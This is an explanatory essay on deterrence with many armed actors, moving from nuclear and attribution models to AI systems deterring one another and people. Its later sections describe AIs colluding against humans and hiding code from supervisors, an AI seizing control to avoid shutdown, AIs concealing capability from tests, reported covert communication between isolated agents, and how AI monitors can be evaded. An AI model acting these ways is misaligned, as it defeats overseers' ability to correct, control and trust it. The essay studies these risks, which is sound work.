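The talks between Washington and Beijing involve two governments, and strategists developed most deterrence theory for two adversaries. Deterrence can also hold among more, as it has among nine nuclear powers. But each new actor could start a war, brings more disputes, and adds another suspect when nobody knows who launched an attack. If weapons became cheap enough for individuals to own, some owners would not care about retaliation.

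### How risk grows with numbers

A group of *n* actors contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and every pair has to stay at peace. Some dangers grow with the number of actors and others with the number of pairs. Suppose each actor has a 0.1 percent chance per year of launching a catastrophic attack because of a false alarm or a reckless leader, regardless of who else is armed. The chance of at least one attack in a given year is then 1 − 0.999^*n*. If wars come from quarrels between pairs, the risk grows much faster as actors are added. The last column of the table assumes each pair has a 0.025 percent chance of war per year, chosen so that the two columns agree for nine actors.

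| Actors | Pairs | Yearly risk, 0.1% per actor | Yearly risk, 0.025% per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.025% |
| 9 | 36 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 4.9% | 26% |
| 200 | 19,900 | 18% | 99% |

Even in the milder column, the time to reach a 50% chance of an attack falls from about 77 years with nine actors to about three and a half years with 200.

The column for pairs overstates the risk, because most pairs of countries have nothing to fight over. Chile and Pakistan could both have nuclear weapons without threatening each other. Both columns also depend on the risks being independent, which they are not. One new sensor could expose many countries' missiles at once, and one war can draw in allies or frighten bystanders into arming. Attacks would then cluster, so there might be fewer bad years than the table implies, but those years would be worse.

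Actors also differ in how likely they are to attack. Suppose 199 of the 200 each have a 0.01 percent chance of attacking each year and the last has a 10 percent chance. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then about 12 percent, and most of that comes from the one actor. The number of armed actors therefore matters partly because a larger group is more likely to include a very dangerous one.

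Rivals can also combine their forces. In Schelling's example, a defender with 400 missiles was safe unless an attacker had about 800. Two rivals with 400 each could disarm that defender only by acting together. A cautious government would build enough missiles to withstand a joint attack, and each of the others would then have to take its larger arsenal into account.

### When nobody knows who attacked

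The more suspects there are, the harder it is for a victim to know whom to retaliate against. Suppose investigators find a clue, such as a style of programming, that is 20 times more likely to appear if one particular state is guilty than if any other is. If there are two suspects, equally likely before the clue is considered, the clue makes that state 95 percent likely to be guilty. With nine suspects the probability is 71 percent, and with fifty it is 29 percent.

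Uncertainty about blame also links the attackers' decisions, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) show in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. In their model, several possible attackers face one defender, and at most one gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then receives evidence that may indicate an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender gains by punishing the guilty party but suffers a larger loss by punishing an innocent one. It retaliates if the chance that the suspect is innocent is less than the ratio of the gain to the loss.

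When attacks are hard to attribute, one state's aggression can weaken deterrence against another. Suppose states A and B attack equally often, and a certain kind of evidence appears after 70 percent of B's attacks and 30 percent of A's. A defender who finds it can be 70 percent sure that B is guilty. If the benefit of correct retaliation is half the harm of a mistake, the defender needs to be more than two-thirds sure, so it strikes B. If A starts attacking twice as often, the same evidence makes B only 54 percent likely to be guilty, and the defender holds back. B can then attack up to about 1.7 times as often as before without this evidence justifying retaliation.

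One state's aggression therefore encourages the others, even if they have no alliance and no interest in one another's success. But the effect is limited, because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks compared with the rest. If B doubled its attacks too, it would be as suspect as it was at the start. This is why the model has a single equilibrium instead of endless escalation.

States already disguise their attacks as those of other states. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence attacked computers at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, when North Korea was an obvious suspect. Investigators also make honest mistakes. In 1998, while preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the United States found intruders in its military networks. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team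 to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Better detection does not always strengthen deterrence. Baliga and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Iran faces possible cyberattacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is at least 75 percent sure of the culprit. Iran at first misses a third of Israel's attacks. It then improves its sensors and detects all of them, but the newly detected attacks look as if they came from Saudi Arabia. Evidence against Saudi Arabia no longer makes Iran 75 percent sure, so Iran stops retaliating on that evidence. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which makes evidence against Israel less reliable too, and Iran stops retaliating against anyone. Israel's attack rate rises from 80 percent of its opportunities to 100 percent, and Saudi Arabia's rises from 50 percent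 to 100 percent.

The model implies some unusual policies. A government that announces in advance how it will retaliate should threaten more retaliation after some attacks, but may do better to threaten less after those hardest to trace. It should also concentrate on the adversaries easiest to deter, even if others are more aggressive. A country that watches only its two main rivals gives smaller ones more freedom to attack, and their attacks then provide cover for the main rivals.

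The model assigns a fixed penalty to mistaken retaliation. But with nuclear weapons, a mistake could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent, and a third party might try to provoke such a mistake by attacking one power and making the attack seem to come from another.

### Weapons for almost anyone

Gubrud expected the United States, Japan and Europe to lead in molecular manufacturing, with Russia, China, India and Israel among the countries close behind. Treder feared that the technology would spread further. In his essay for IEET, he warned that far more countries could have nanotechnology weapons than have nuclear ones, which would make regional conflicts more dangerous and tempt governments to attack neighbours before those neighbours acquired the technology.

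He also expected rivals to emerge inside countries. A portable factory that could make weapons could arm a faction as easily as an army, and Treder imagined repeated coups, civil wars, and nations breaking up into hostile tribes. If each of 200 countries split into three armed factions, the world would have 600 actors and nearly 180,000 pairs. Many of these pairs would be neighbours who had just fought each other.

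Treder's last group was terrorists with no country of their own. Their lack of territory makes them harder to deter, but not impossible to deter. Their leaders may care about their lives, families or money, and a government that shelters them can be threatened with retaliation against its cities. That threat still depends on tracing the attack.

People who do not mind dying are harder to deter, but they may still give up a plan that looks likely to fail. Better defences and tighter control of materials can therefore work where threats do not. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. In 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. It would probably have killed many more if deadlier weapons had been easier to make.

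In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion using only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that world, no government could keep the method secret for long or remove the materials from circulation. Hundreds of people would probably each destroy a city, whether out of hatred, for ransom, because of mental illness, or to see what would happen.

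Nick Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people. If the share were exactly one in a million and only 1,000 specialists could use a weapon, the chance that at least one of them belonged to this group would be about 0.1 percent. If a million people could use it, the chance would be about 63 percent. If a hundred million could, about a hundred of them would be expected to belong to the group.

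The more damage one attack does, the harder a weapon can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if a team of five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might lower the danger by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to ruin civilisation with a new weapon. It might be one, a thousand or a million. If each power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving their number helps only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. The chance of that is about 5 percent if the range spans six powers of ten and about 10 percent if it spans three.

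Bostrom's general hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless governments become much better at policing their populations and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Cheap weapons could cause it. So could a "safe first strike", in which a few powerful states gain a strong incentive to attack. He thinks molecular manufacturing and AI are among the technologies that might create that situation. It can arise with only two actors and ordinary motives, so better relations between governments could remove much of the danger. Bostrom notes that a safe first strike would be far less alarming between countries like Finland and Sweden.

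Bostrom leaves open whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the common claim that small groups are becoming more destructive, and says he has yet to see a data series showing this. That is a fair objection to confident predictions, but we can learn little from past attacks about a weapon that nobody has invented. Aum Shinrikyo is also evidence that at least one well-funded group was limited more by a lack of means than by a lack of will.

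### How many actors are there now?

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The number of actors with advanced AI depends on whether one counts those who can build the best systems or those who can use systems nearly as good. A few companies, most of them American, build the leading models. But other companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission.

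Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general index in September 2026, the highest of any model. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of open-weight models from two other Chinese companies at 45 and 44. The best open-weight model was about 12 points behind the top score, but it would have been less than seven points behind the top score at the start of that month, which was 53. Because one new release can change the gap that much, the gap is hard to convert into months. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so Wildeford and Delaney's 2025 estimate that China was about six months behind the United States is a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag.

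A lag of six months would help against some dangers but not others. If a leading model became able to break into a common operating system in January, engineers would have until July to patch it before everyone had a model that could do the same. If the model could design a disease, six months would probably be too short. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and producing enough for everyone took much longer.

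Few of the people who download an open-weight model could run enough copies of it for recursive self-improvement, so publishing one adds many more potential terrorists and hackers than contenders for world domination. Sabotaging a few large data centres would not stop these terrorists and hackers, and the developer cannot take the model back once people have copied it.

### The case for more nuclear powers

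Some political scientists have argued that a larger number of nuclear states could make war less likely. Kenneth Waltz, who subtitled his 1981 essay *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* "More May Be Better", thought nuclear weapons made governments careful because a mistake would be so destructive. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, reports that he expected weak states to be the most cautious and thought Iraq would have behaved more carefully with a bomb than without one. Waltz's *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990) called the weapons "a tremendous force for peace".

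Scott Sagan disagreed with Waltz in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He argued that "more will be worse" because armed forces have accidents, misjudge their enemies, and follow routines that suit the organisation better than the country. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), the debate is unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

India and Pakistan fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. The weapons did not prevent the war, though they may have helped keep it small.

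Waltz's argument also depends on nuclear weapons spreading slowly. He counted seven nuclear states in the first 35 years, and the total has risen by only two since. This slow pace gave each newcomer time to protect its weapons and learn how its neighbours behaved. An AI model can reach every country on the day of its release. Waltz was writing about governments, which have populations and territory to lose.

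A better argument for having more armed actors is that it makes it harder for any one of them to rule the world. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of disarming a single nuclear rival has only a 43 percent chance of disarming all of eight rivals, if the chances are independent. Any rival that escaped could retaliate. But if all eight shared a weakness that the attacker could exploit, the larger number would offer little protection.

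Other countries can also join together to punish an aggressor, as they did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. That coalition took more than five months to assemble and begin its attack. Eight countries, each as strong as the aggressor, would together have eight times its strength, but an aggressor with self-copying factories could cancel that advantage with a head start of three doublings. That would take 45 minutes if the factories doubled every 15 minutes, or three years if they doubled annually. Each coalition member would also have a reason to wait and let the others do the fighting.

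### A veto for every rival

Having many rivals also makes it harder to complete a dangerous AI project. Under MAIM, any state able to sabotage a project can block it, even if every other state would let it continue. Suppose each rival has a 20 percent chance of noticing and stopping a dangerous project, and a 2 percent chance per year of sabotaging a harmless one by mistake.

| Rivals able to sabotage | Chance that a dangerous project is stopped | Chance of mistaken sabotage in one year | In five years |
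|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 6% | 26% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 64% |

Ten rivals would be very likely to stop a dangerous project, but they would have about an 18 percent chance each year of making at least one mistaken attack. The least cautious of them would largely determine how often such attacks happened. A state might also call a competitor's project dangerous to hold that competitor back.

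If states judged independently, requiring two to agree before either acted would reduce the chance of mistaken sabotage from 18 percent to under 2 percent, but it would also reduce the chance of stopping a dangerous project from 89 percent to 62 percent. The tradeoff seems good if states follow the rule, but a frightened state could ignore it and attack in secret. With ten possible saboteurs, the victim might never learn which one was responsible. Under the model of uncertain blame, each state would probably be more willing to attack because the others could be blamed.

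### Fewer owners

The most direct remedy is to keep the number of armed actors small. Nonproliferation has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because few people need enriched uranium. It could also work for some biological weapons. Bostrom suggests that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. Nonproliferation is much harder to apply to a general-purpose factory that everyone wants, and it is nearly useless against a file that people have already downloaded.

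Keeping the number of owners small may also require force, as in Israel's raid on Iraq and the attacks on Iran. Treder's worry about preventive strikes applies here, since a country about to lose its chance to acquire a weapon has reason to hurry and hide its work. The existing owners would also be asking others to give up weapons that the owners themselves keep.

Gubrud wanted to change the relationship between states instead. He argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that avoiding war would ultimately require an integrated security system, "in effect a single global regime". Countries would begin with intrusive inspections and shared military arrangements, then develop common laws by agreement, while keeping their own laws and customs at home. He did not want a world government that might become a tyranny, and hoped that gradual agreement would avoid one.

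Gubrud's plan would remove the separate armies whose fear of each other causes the problem. But countries would have to give up some independence before they had much reason to trust the system. Gubrud allowed that a country with a large enough lead could impose its own world order. He wrote that it would have at most a few years to decide whether to do so, and he doubted that any country would get that far ahead.

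Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the most complete form of central control a singleton. This is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI system. Gubrud's regime would come close to a singleton in military matters but leave most other decisions to national governments.

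A single authority would leave no rival states, so it could forbid first strikes, even those that would be safe for the attacker. Individuals with cheap weapons would still be a danger, and Bostrom thinks stopping them might require watching everyone. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which people wear a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world economic output.

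False accusations would be a bigger problem than the financial cost. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each year, it would accuse about eight million innocent people. If one person in a million were a real plotter, there would be only about 8,000 to find. Bostrom expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

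He acknowledges the political dangers but doesn't try to settle whether they outweigh the benefits. Constant surveillance could protect a dictator from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, list "worldwide oppressive governance" among the catastrophic risks of molecular manufacturing, alongside a fast arms race leading to global war.

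Neighbouring states can take in refugees from a cruel government, refuse to trade with it or defeat it, but a singleton would have no neighbours. Control of a singleton would also be so valuable that coups and civil wars could replace wars between states. Its surveillance might even create new enemies willing to die to destroy it.

Governments may not be able to wait until a weapon appears before building a surveillance system. Bostrom points out that the superpowers spent decades under the threat of nuclear war and agreed only to limited disarmament. An easy method of mass killing might spread within days, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Hanson warns that unlikely but extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. His objection is strongest here, because a government that built the system early would be accepting a sure loss of privacy and some risk of tyranny to guard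 against a weapon that might never exist.

A narrower authority would be less dangerous. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone rejects and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, not control over what people say or how they run their economies. Several countries could share command of the authority's forces, and courts could limit what its inspectors searched for. But the authority would need enough force to defeat a powerful state that refused to obey, and it could use the same force to defeat states that had broken no rule.

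## Would superintelligent agents deter one another, and would humans be safe?

Bostrom's single world authority could be an AI system, but there might instead be many powerful AI systems with different goals. If they could act on those goals, they would themselves be part of the balance of power. Each might stop the others from taking over, as rival states do. People would be safe only if this mutual restraint also kept the systems from harming them.

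### Setting AIs to watch one another

Eric Drexler's active shields relied on machines to police other machines, and he later applied a similar idea to AI. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could use superintelligent systems without trusting any of them. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes a process in which several AI systems compete to propose plans and others look for flaws. People choose a plan, with advice from further competing systems. Specialised AIs then carry it out in small steps while others watch the budget and report problems.

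The AIs might conspire, but Drexler thinks people can make that very difficult. Conspiracy is hardest among many different actors who have few ways to communicate, make one decision each instead of dealing with each other repeatedly, and can be exposed by a single defector. Drexler points out that engineers have ordinary reasons to prefer this arrangement. Different systems produce better proposals, independent critics catch more mistakes, and a model that doesn't change between tasks gives steadier results.

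The more AIs a plot needs to keep silent, the less each can expect to gain by joining. Suppose an AI gets 1 point for reporting a plot. If it joins, it gets 100 points if all the others stay silent and nothing if anyone talks. It thinks each of the others is 90 percent likely to stay silent, independently of the rest. With ten others, the chance that all stay silent is 35 percent, so joining is worth 35 points on average. With 44 others, the chance is just under 1 percent, so reporting is the better choice.

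This protection disappears if the AIs have good reason to trust each other, or if they are copies of one model, because copies may all make the same decision. If the AI in the example were 99.9 percent sure of each of the 44 others, joining would be worth about 96.

The AI systems Drexler describes answer questions and perform limited tasks inside an arrangement that people control. They are not independent powers with their own weapons. He accepts that careless or malicious people might build something more dangerous, and wants to use advanced AI to prepare defences against it.

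A bolder hope is that independent AIs would balance one another as states do. Each would resist a rival's bid for dominance, because a dominant rival would end its chance to pursue its own goals. Having more AIs also makes it more likely that at least one shares human values. If each had a 10 percent chance of sharing them, a single ruling AI would have a 10 percent chance of being friendly, while a group of 20 independently built AIs would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one friendly AI.

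### Deals that leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks such a balance would not protect people. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he expects 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because they could inspect each other's code and work out who would keep a bargain, and people could not.

A simple example shows how reading code can replace trust. Two AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, and each submits a program that can read the other's. If both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and otherwise cheats, both cooperate. Neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other program would then cheat. The bargain holds even if the two AIs never meet again. In the plot example, it would remove the doubt that made joining unwise.

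Real superintelligences would have different code, so they would have to prove things about each other's behaviour. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to make staples designing tiny machines, and an AI that wants to make paperclips checking the designs. The designer commits to give half the universe to any checker that approves its design, and the checker approves if it can verify the commitment. Alternatively, the designer could hide code in its design for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker would see this code, but the human supervisors would not.

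*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* uses the example of three suspects whom the police question separately. Two of them know each other well enough to guess each other's alibi, so their stories match and the third suspect's looks like a lie, even if they bear him no ill will. Superintelligences might likewise predict one another better than they could predict people or people could predict them.

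Two AIs could make such a deal even if their goals differed. If people were going to shut both down, each AI would do better with an even chance of controlling the future than with no chance. An exception would be a pair with exactly opposite goals, such as one AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible and one that wanted as few as possible. But one AI could also side with people against the other in return for a promised share of the resources. Which alliance formed would depend on how much each partner could offer and which partners could trust each other's promises.

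Yudkowsky's argument requires an AI to prove how its partner will behave by inspecting the partner's code. Nobody can do this with current models, which consist of billions of numbers. The AI would also have to confirm that its partner was actually running the code it saw, as an AI inspector would in a rival's data centre. Drexler's limits on communication would make both tasks harder, but those limits can fail. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and cooperated.

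Drexler's case is therefore strongest when large groups of different systems work on short tasks and cannot verify each other's intentions. It is much weaker when two closely related AIs check each other's work for months. It also has to hold until people have better defences, and later systems may find ways to verify promises that present ones cannot.

### Peace among AIs

Even a stable peace among AIs might leave people unprotected. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that did not want to fight each other over Africa agreed on rules for claiming territory there, and no African ruler took part. AIs might similarly divide land, energy and chips without consulting humans.

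Nuclear deterrence protects cities because governments care what happens to them. An AI that did not value people would have no such reason to hold back if a rival threatened a city. Threats to its power stations and data centres might deter it instead, and people would be safe only while they lived near something it wanted to keep or supplied something it needed.

A strong AI that cared about people could protect them by threatening to retaliate against any other AI that harmed them, as the United States does for allies without nuclear weapons. The other AIs would have to believe that it would accept serious losses to defend people. It would also have to stay strong while spending some of its resources on people.

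### What would an AI fear losing?

A threat has to be aimed at something the other side values. Threatening to kill a government's leaders is serious, but an AI may be able to copy itself. An attacker would struggle to destroy every copy, just as it would struggle to destroy every submarine in a large missile fleet.

Stored copies of AIs could stabilise relations among them, since none could expect to eliminate the others by surprise. They would also make it harder for people to threaten an AI with destruction. But a stored copy cannot do anything without chips and electricity, so an AI that needed computing power to pursue its goals could still fear losing it, even if it did not care about its own survival. An AI that wanted to make paperclips might fear an attack on its factories more than an attack on itself.

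Limiting a war could be harder. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people and AIs may lack shared focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. Human armies have stopped at coastlines and borders, spared civilians, and refrained from using nuclear weapons. An AI might have no civilians, cities or territory of its own, so people would have nothing comparable to spare in return.

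Goldstein illustrates the difficulty with a choice between limited and total war. Each number is the payoff to one side.

| | Enemy fights a limited war | Enemy fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both limit the war. But with these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks its enemy is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Without familiar boundaries, both sides may lack that confidence.

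Goldstein suggests giving AIs physical territory, which would create a boundary both sides could recognise and give people something to threaten. But the territory might contain the factories and power stations they needed to become independent, so people would be strengthening the AIs they hoped to restrain.

### Racing to make the first threat

An AI that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Suppose two AIs are dividing ten units of resources. Each can remain flexible or bind itself to refuse anything less than eight. If both bind themselves, they fight and get nothing.

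| | Rival stays flexible | Rival commits to eight |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 5 | 2 |
| Commit to eight | 8 | 0 |

If one AI can show that it has already committed to a demand, its rival does best to give in. Each AI therefore wants to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully or checked what the other has done. Kokotajlo (2019) warned in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could end in disaster.

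If neither AI can see the other's choice, neither can gain by changing its behaviour when both commit 60 percent of the time. They then clash in 36 percent of cases. If each loses ten units in a clash instead of ending up with nothing, they commit 20 percent of the time and clash in 4 percent of cases. Making war worse makes clashes rarer, as in nuclear deterrence, but each AI is still tempted to commit.

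The race depends on how the AIs respond to bullying. Kokotajlo has in mind agents that consider only the consequences of their present options, not how those options came about. Such an agent takes the two units because two is better than nothing. An agent known to refuse unfair demands would get nothing if bullied, but others would have no reason to bully it.

Superintelligent agents might all see the advantage of refusing, but an AI could make a binding commitment before it could understand the problem. Two AIs might also disagree about what was fair, and each would then treat the other's refusal as bullying.

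*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) allows for more flexible commitments. Two AIs each choose a bargaining procedure, then learn each other's procedures and state their demands. One AI might commit to demanding everything if it can prove that its rival would give in, and otherwise to accepting no less than half. If the demands are still incompatible, such as 50 percent and 70 percent, each AI does what it said it would do if bargaining failed.

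An AI may even gain by ignoring a rival's messages, because the rival has less reason to make an early threat if it won't be heard in time to influence anyone. But the rival might ignore messages for the same reason, and both could then end up committed to incompatible demands.

The model leaves out private information, reputations and groups of more than two. It also assumes that the AIs' commitments are fully believable, which may be the hardest part to achieve in practice. It does not assume that the AIs will guess each other's strategies correctly, which is sensible because a race to commit leaves little time to learn them.

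Developers could try to make such clashes less harmful. They might require a delay before any commitment became binding, so that both AIs could withdraw incompatible demands. Or they could give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what it really values. If an AI cared as much about a worthless token as about a city, a rival might threaten the token instead, and carrying out the threat would hurt no one. For this to work, the rival would have to believe that the AI had the surrogate goal, and the AI would have to keep that goal when threatened.

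### When would an AI attack people?

People might try to deter an AI by keeping the power to switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that can accept the risk of shutdown or seize control. The AI earns one unit of reward for each period it keeps running, and values reward in each period at a fraction *g* of reward in the period before. People have a fixed chance *p* of shutting it down in each period. Seizing control subtracts *C* from its total reward and permanently removes the risk of shutdown.

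Staying cooperative is worth 1 / (1 − *g*(1 − *p*)), and taking over is worth *g* / (1 − *g*) − *C*. The AI attacks if taking over is worth more. The table applies these formulas to a patient AI with *g* = 0.99, for which a takeover is worth 99 before subtracting *C*.

| Chance of shutdown in each period | Value of cooperating | Highest cost at which a takeover pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 |
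| 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | No takeover pays |

In this model, the AI's reason to attack is that people might shut it down. They are equally likely to do so however well it behaves, so restraint doesn't make it any safer. False alarms weaken deterrence between states in the same way.

Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists if the AI would gain, or would lose nothing, by confronting people. When both sides understand each other's incentives, people expect an attack and try to shut the AI down first. Peace can last if the AI would lose by attacking, because neither side then has a reason to act first.

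The conclusion follows when the AI expects to gain. When it would neither gain nor lose, a cooperative AI would have no reason to change, and neither would people who trusted it. War then follows only if people fear that an indifferent AI might attack anyway, which would be reasonable but is an extra assumption.

A more important limit is that takeovers always succeed in the model. Suppose instead that a takeover can fail, leaving the AI with nothing. With a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period and a takeover cost of 10, the patient AI should attack only if its chance of success is above about 61 percent. Better security could then deter the AI without changing its goals.

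Saklakov also shows that an aligned AI never attacks, but he represents alignment as an enormous penalty for confrontation, so this result nearly restates the assumption. The main model has one AI and one human authority. He conjectures, but does not prove, that a single AI with something to gain could destabilise a world of many AIs.

### Bargaining with an AI

Goldstein asks why people and AIs would fight when they could divide the resources and avoid the damage. He argues that two familiar causes of war would be unusually strong with AIs of roughly human-level power: shifts in power and disagreement about who would win.

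Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources and the winner would take the rest. If each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each expects 48 percent of the original total from fighting, and they can still agree on a division. If each thinks its chance is 70 percent, each expects 56 percent. Those expectations add up to 112 percent, so no peaceful division can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

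Such disagreement is likely because nobody has fought this kind of war before and AI abilities are hard to measure. A test score does not measure how well an AI would fight. People may also be overconfident because they are used to thinking of AIs as tools. If they were certain they would win, they would offer at most 20 percent, and an AI that put its own chance of winning above 25 percent would prefer to fight.

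The commitment problem that can lead declining states to attack also applies here, since an AI may be much stronger in a year. Some possible compromises would themselves shift the balance of power. If people let an AI improve itself in return for peace, it becomes a more dangerous opponent, and if the AI accepts an off-switch, it gives up power it cannot easily recover. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI and letting AIs take part in democratic institutions.

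Legal rights might also give AIs a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose basic private-law rights, such as the rights to make contracts and own property, so that AIs could gain more from repeated trade than from violence. They say these rights are "not a panacea". An AI will value trade with people only while people have something to offer.

### When people have less to offer

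Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and AIs dividing a fixed stock of resources. Mohseni compares each possible bargain with life before AI, so a peaceful outcome can still leave people worse off.

If the AI does not care about people, people have two sources of leverage over it. One is the share of its output that it would lose without their cooperation. The other is the damage they could do if bargaining failed, measured as a share of what the AI could produce. People will be as well off as before only if these two shares add up to more than the share of resources they need for that.

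Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only 20 percent of them. If the AI would lose 30 percent of its output without human help, a good bargain is possible without any threat. If it would lose only 5 percent, people must be able to destroy more than 15 percent of what it could produce. Destroying 10 units is enough if the AI can produce 50, because that is 20 percent of the total, but too little if it can produce 500, because that is only 2 percent.

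A threat would deter an AI for longer if the damage it threatened grew with the AI's capability. For example, cutting off half the AI's electricity would reduce its output by roughly half, however productive it had become. Such a threat is closer to nuclear deterrence. But an AI that expected this attack would spread out its power supplies, and its growing capability would help it do so.

Leverage makes a good bargain possible but does not guarantee one. An AI with much more bargaining power than people may give them only enough to keep them working, or only what they would keep if talks failed. Either could be less than they had before AI.

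Competition among AIs for human partners can help people, but only by as much as their cooperation is worth. If human cooperation raises an AI's output by an amount worth 30 percent of the resources, competing AIs may bid until people receive the whole 30 percent. If it later adds only 2 percent, people get at most 2 percent, however many AIs compete. If the AIs are copies of one model, they may not bid against each other at all.

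### Would one friendly AI be enough?

Once an AI no longer needs people and cannot be threatened by them, how it treats them depends on how much it cares about them. In Mohseni's formula, if people still need a fifth of the resources, an AI with a capability of 1 must give human welfare at least 24 percent of the weight in its goals. The minimum rises to 76 percent at a capability of 10 and 97 percent at 100. The exact percentages depend on the units, but the minimum rises because an AI with more uses for resources gives up more when it leaves some to people.

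The trend depends on the AI always wanting more. An AI satisfied with a limited amount would give up little by leaving people alone. The required weight could also stop rising if people needed fewer resources as technology improved. Mohseni accepts both exceptions and agrees that people would lose nothing if an independent AI took nothing they had.

Generosity is harder to maintain when there are many AIs, because an AI that gives resources away grows more slowly than one that keeps them. Suppose a friendly AI gives people a fifth of its resources every year, a selfish one gives nothing, and each doubles what it keeps. If they start equal, the selfish AI has about nine times as much after ten years. An 88 percent chance that at least one of 20 AIs is friendly is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

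Even if all AIs care about people, each may rely on the others to support them. When one AI supports people, every other AI that cares about them benefits without giving anything itself. In Mohseni's model of this problem, an AI gives only after every AI that cares more has given everything it has. If even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to the level needed to match life before AI, or below it.

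Punishing selfish AIs can protect the friendly ones. If friendly AIs give people 20 percent of their resources, selfish AIs must lose, on average, more than 20 percent of theirs to penalties. Monitors that confiscate half of a selfish AI's resources must therefore catch it more than 40 percent of the time.

If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, selfish AIs will gradually appear among them too. If friendly monitors catch 80 percent of selfish AIs and selfish monitors catch none, the friendly AIs persist as long as fewer than half the population is selfish. Beyond that point, the selfish ones take over. Mohseni recommends finding monitors outside the population they watch, which fits Drexler's preference for diverse critics.

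These results assume that evolution favours AIs that keep more resources. While people decide which systems to copy, they may choose differently, because companies retire models that customers or regulators distrust. Mohseni counts such retirement as a punishment. This punishment would weaken if AIs took over those decisions or learned to hide their selfishness.

### Friendly AIs may hide their strength too

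Mohseni also considers an AI that knows people will halt it if they discover how capable it is. Let *V* be what the AI gains by continuing and *h* the probability that a test exposes its concealment. Hiding its capability is worthwhile if the AI gives up less than (1 − *h*)*V* to do so. If *V* is 10 and tests catch 30 percent of attempts, the AI should hide if it gives up less than 7.

Under this condition, every highly capable AI hides its ability, including those that care about people. A friendly AI may value continuing to run because it could do more good, so concealment does not prove hostility. This result holds only if highly capable AIs are fairly uncommon and an AI's friendliness is unrelated to its capability. If highly capable AIs were common, people would halt even those that seemed weak.

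Schelling argued that a state with no plans to attack should want its enemy to see that. A friendly AI has the same reason to reveal its intentions only if people consider them when deciding whether to halt it, rather than halting every capable AI. Mohseni advises governments not to base such decisions on capability alone, but they would then need a reliable way to tell whether an AI is friendly.

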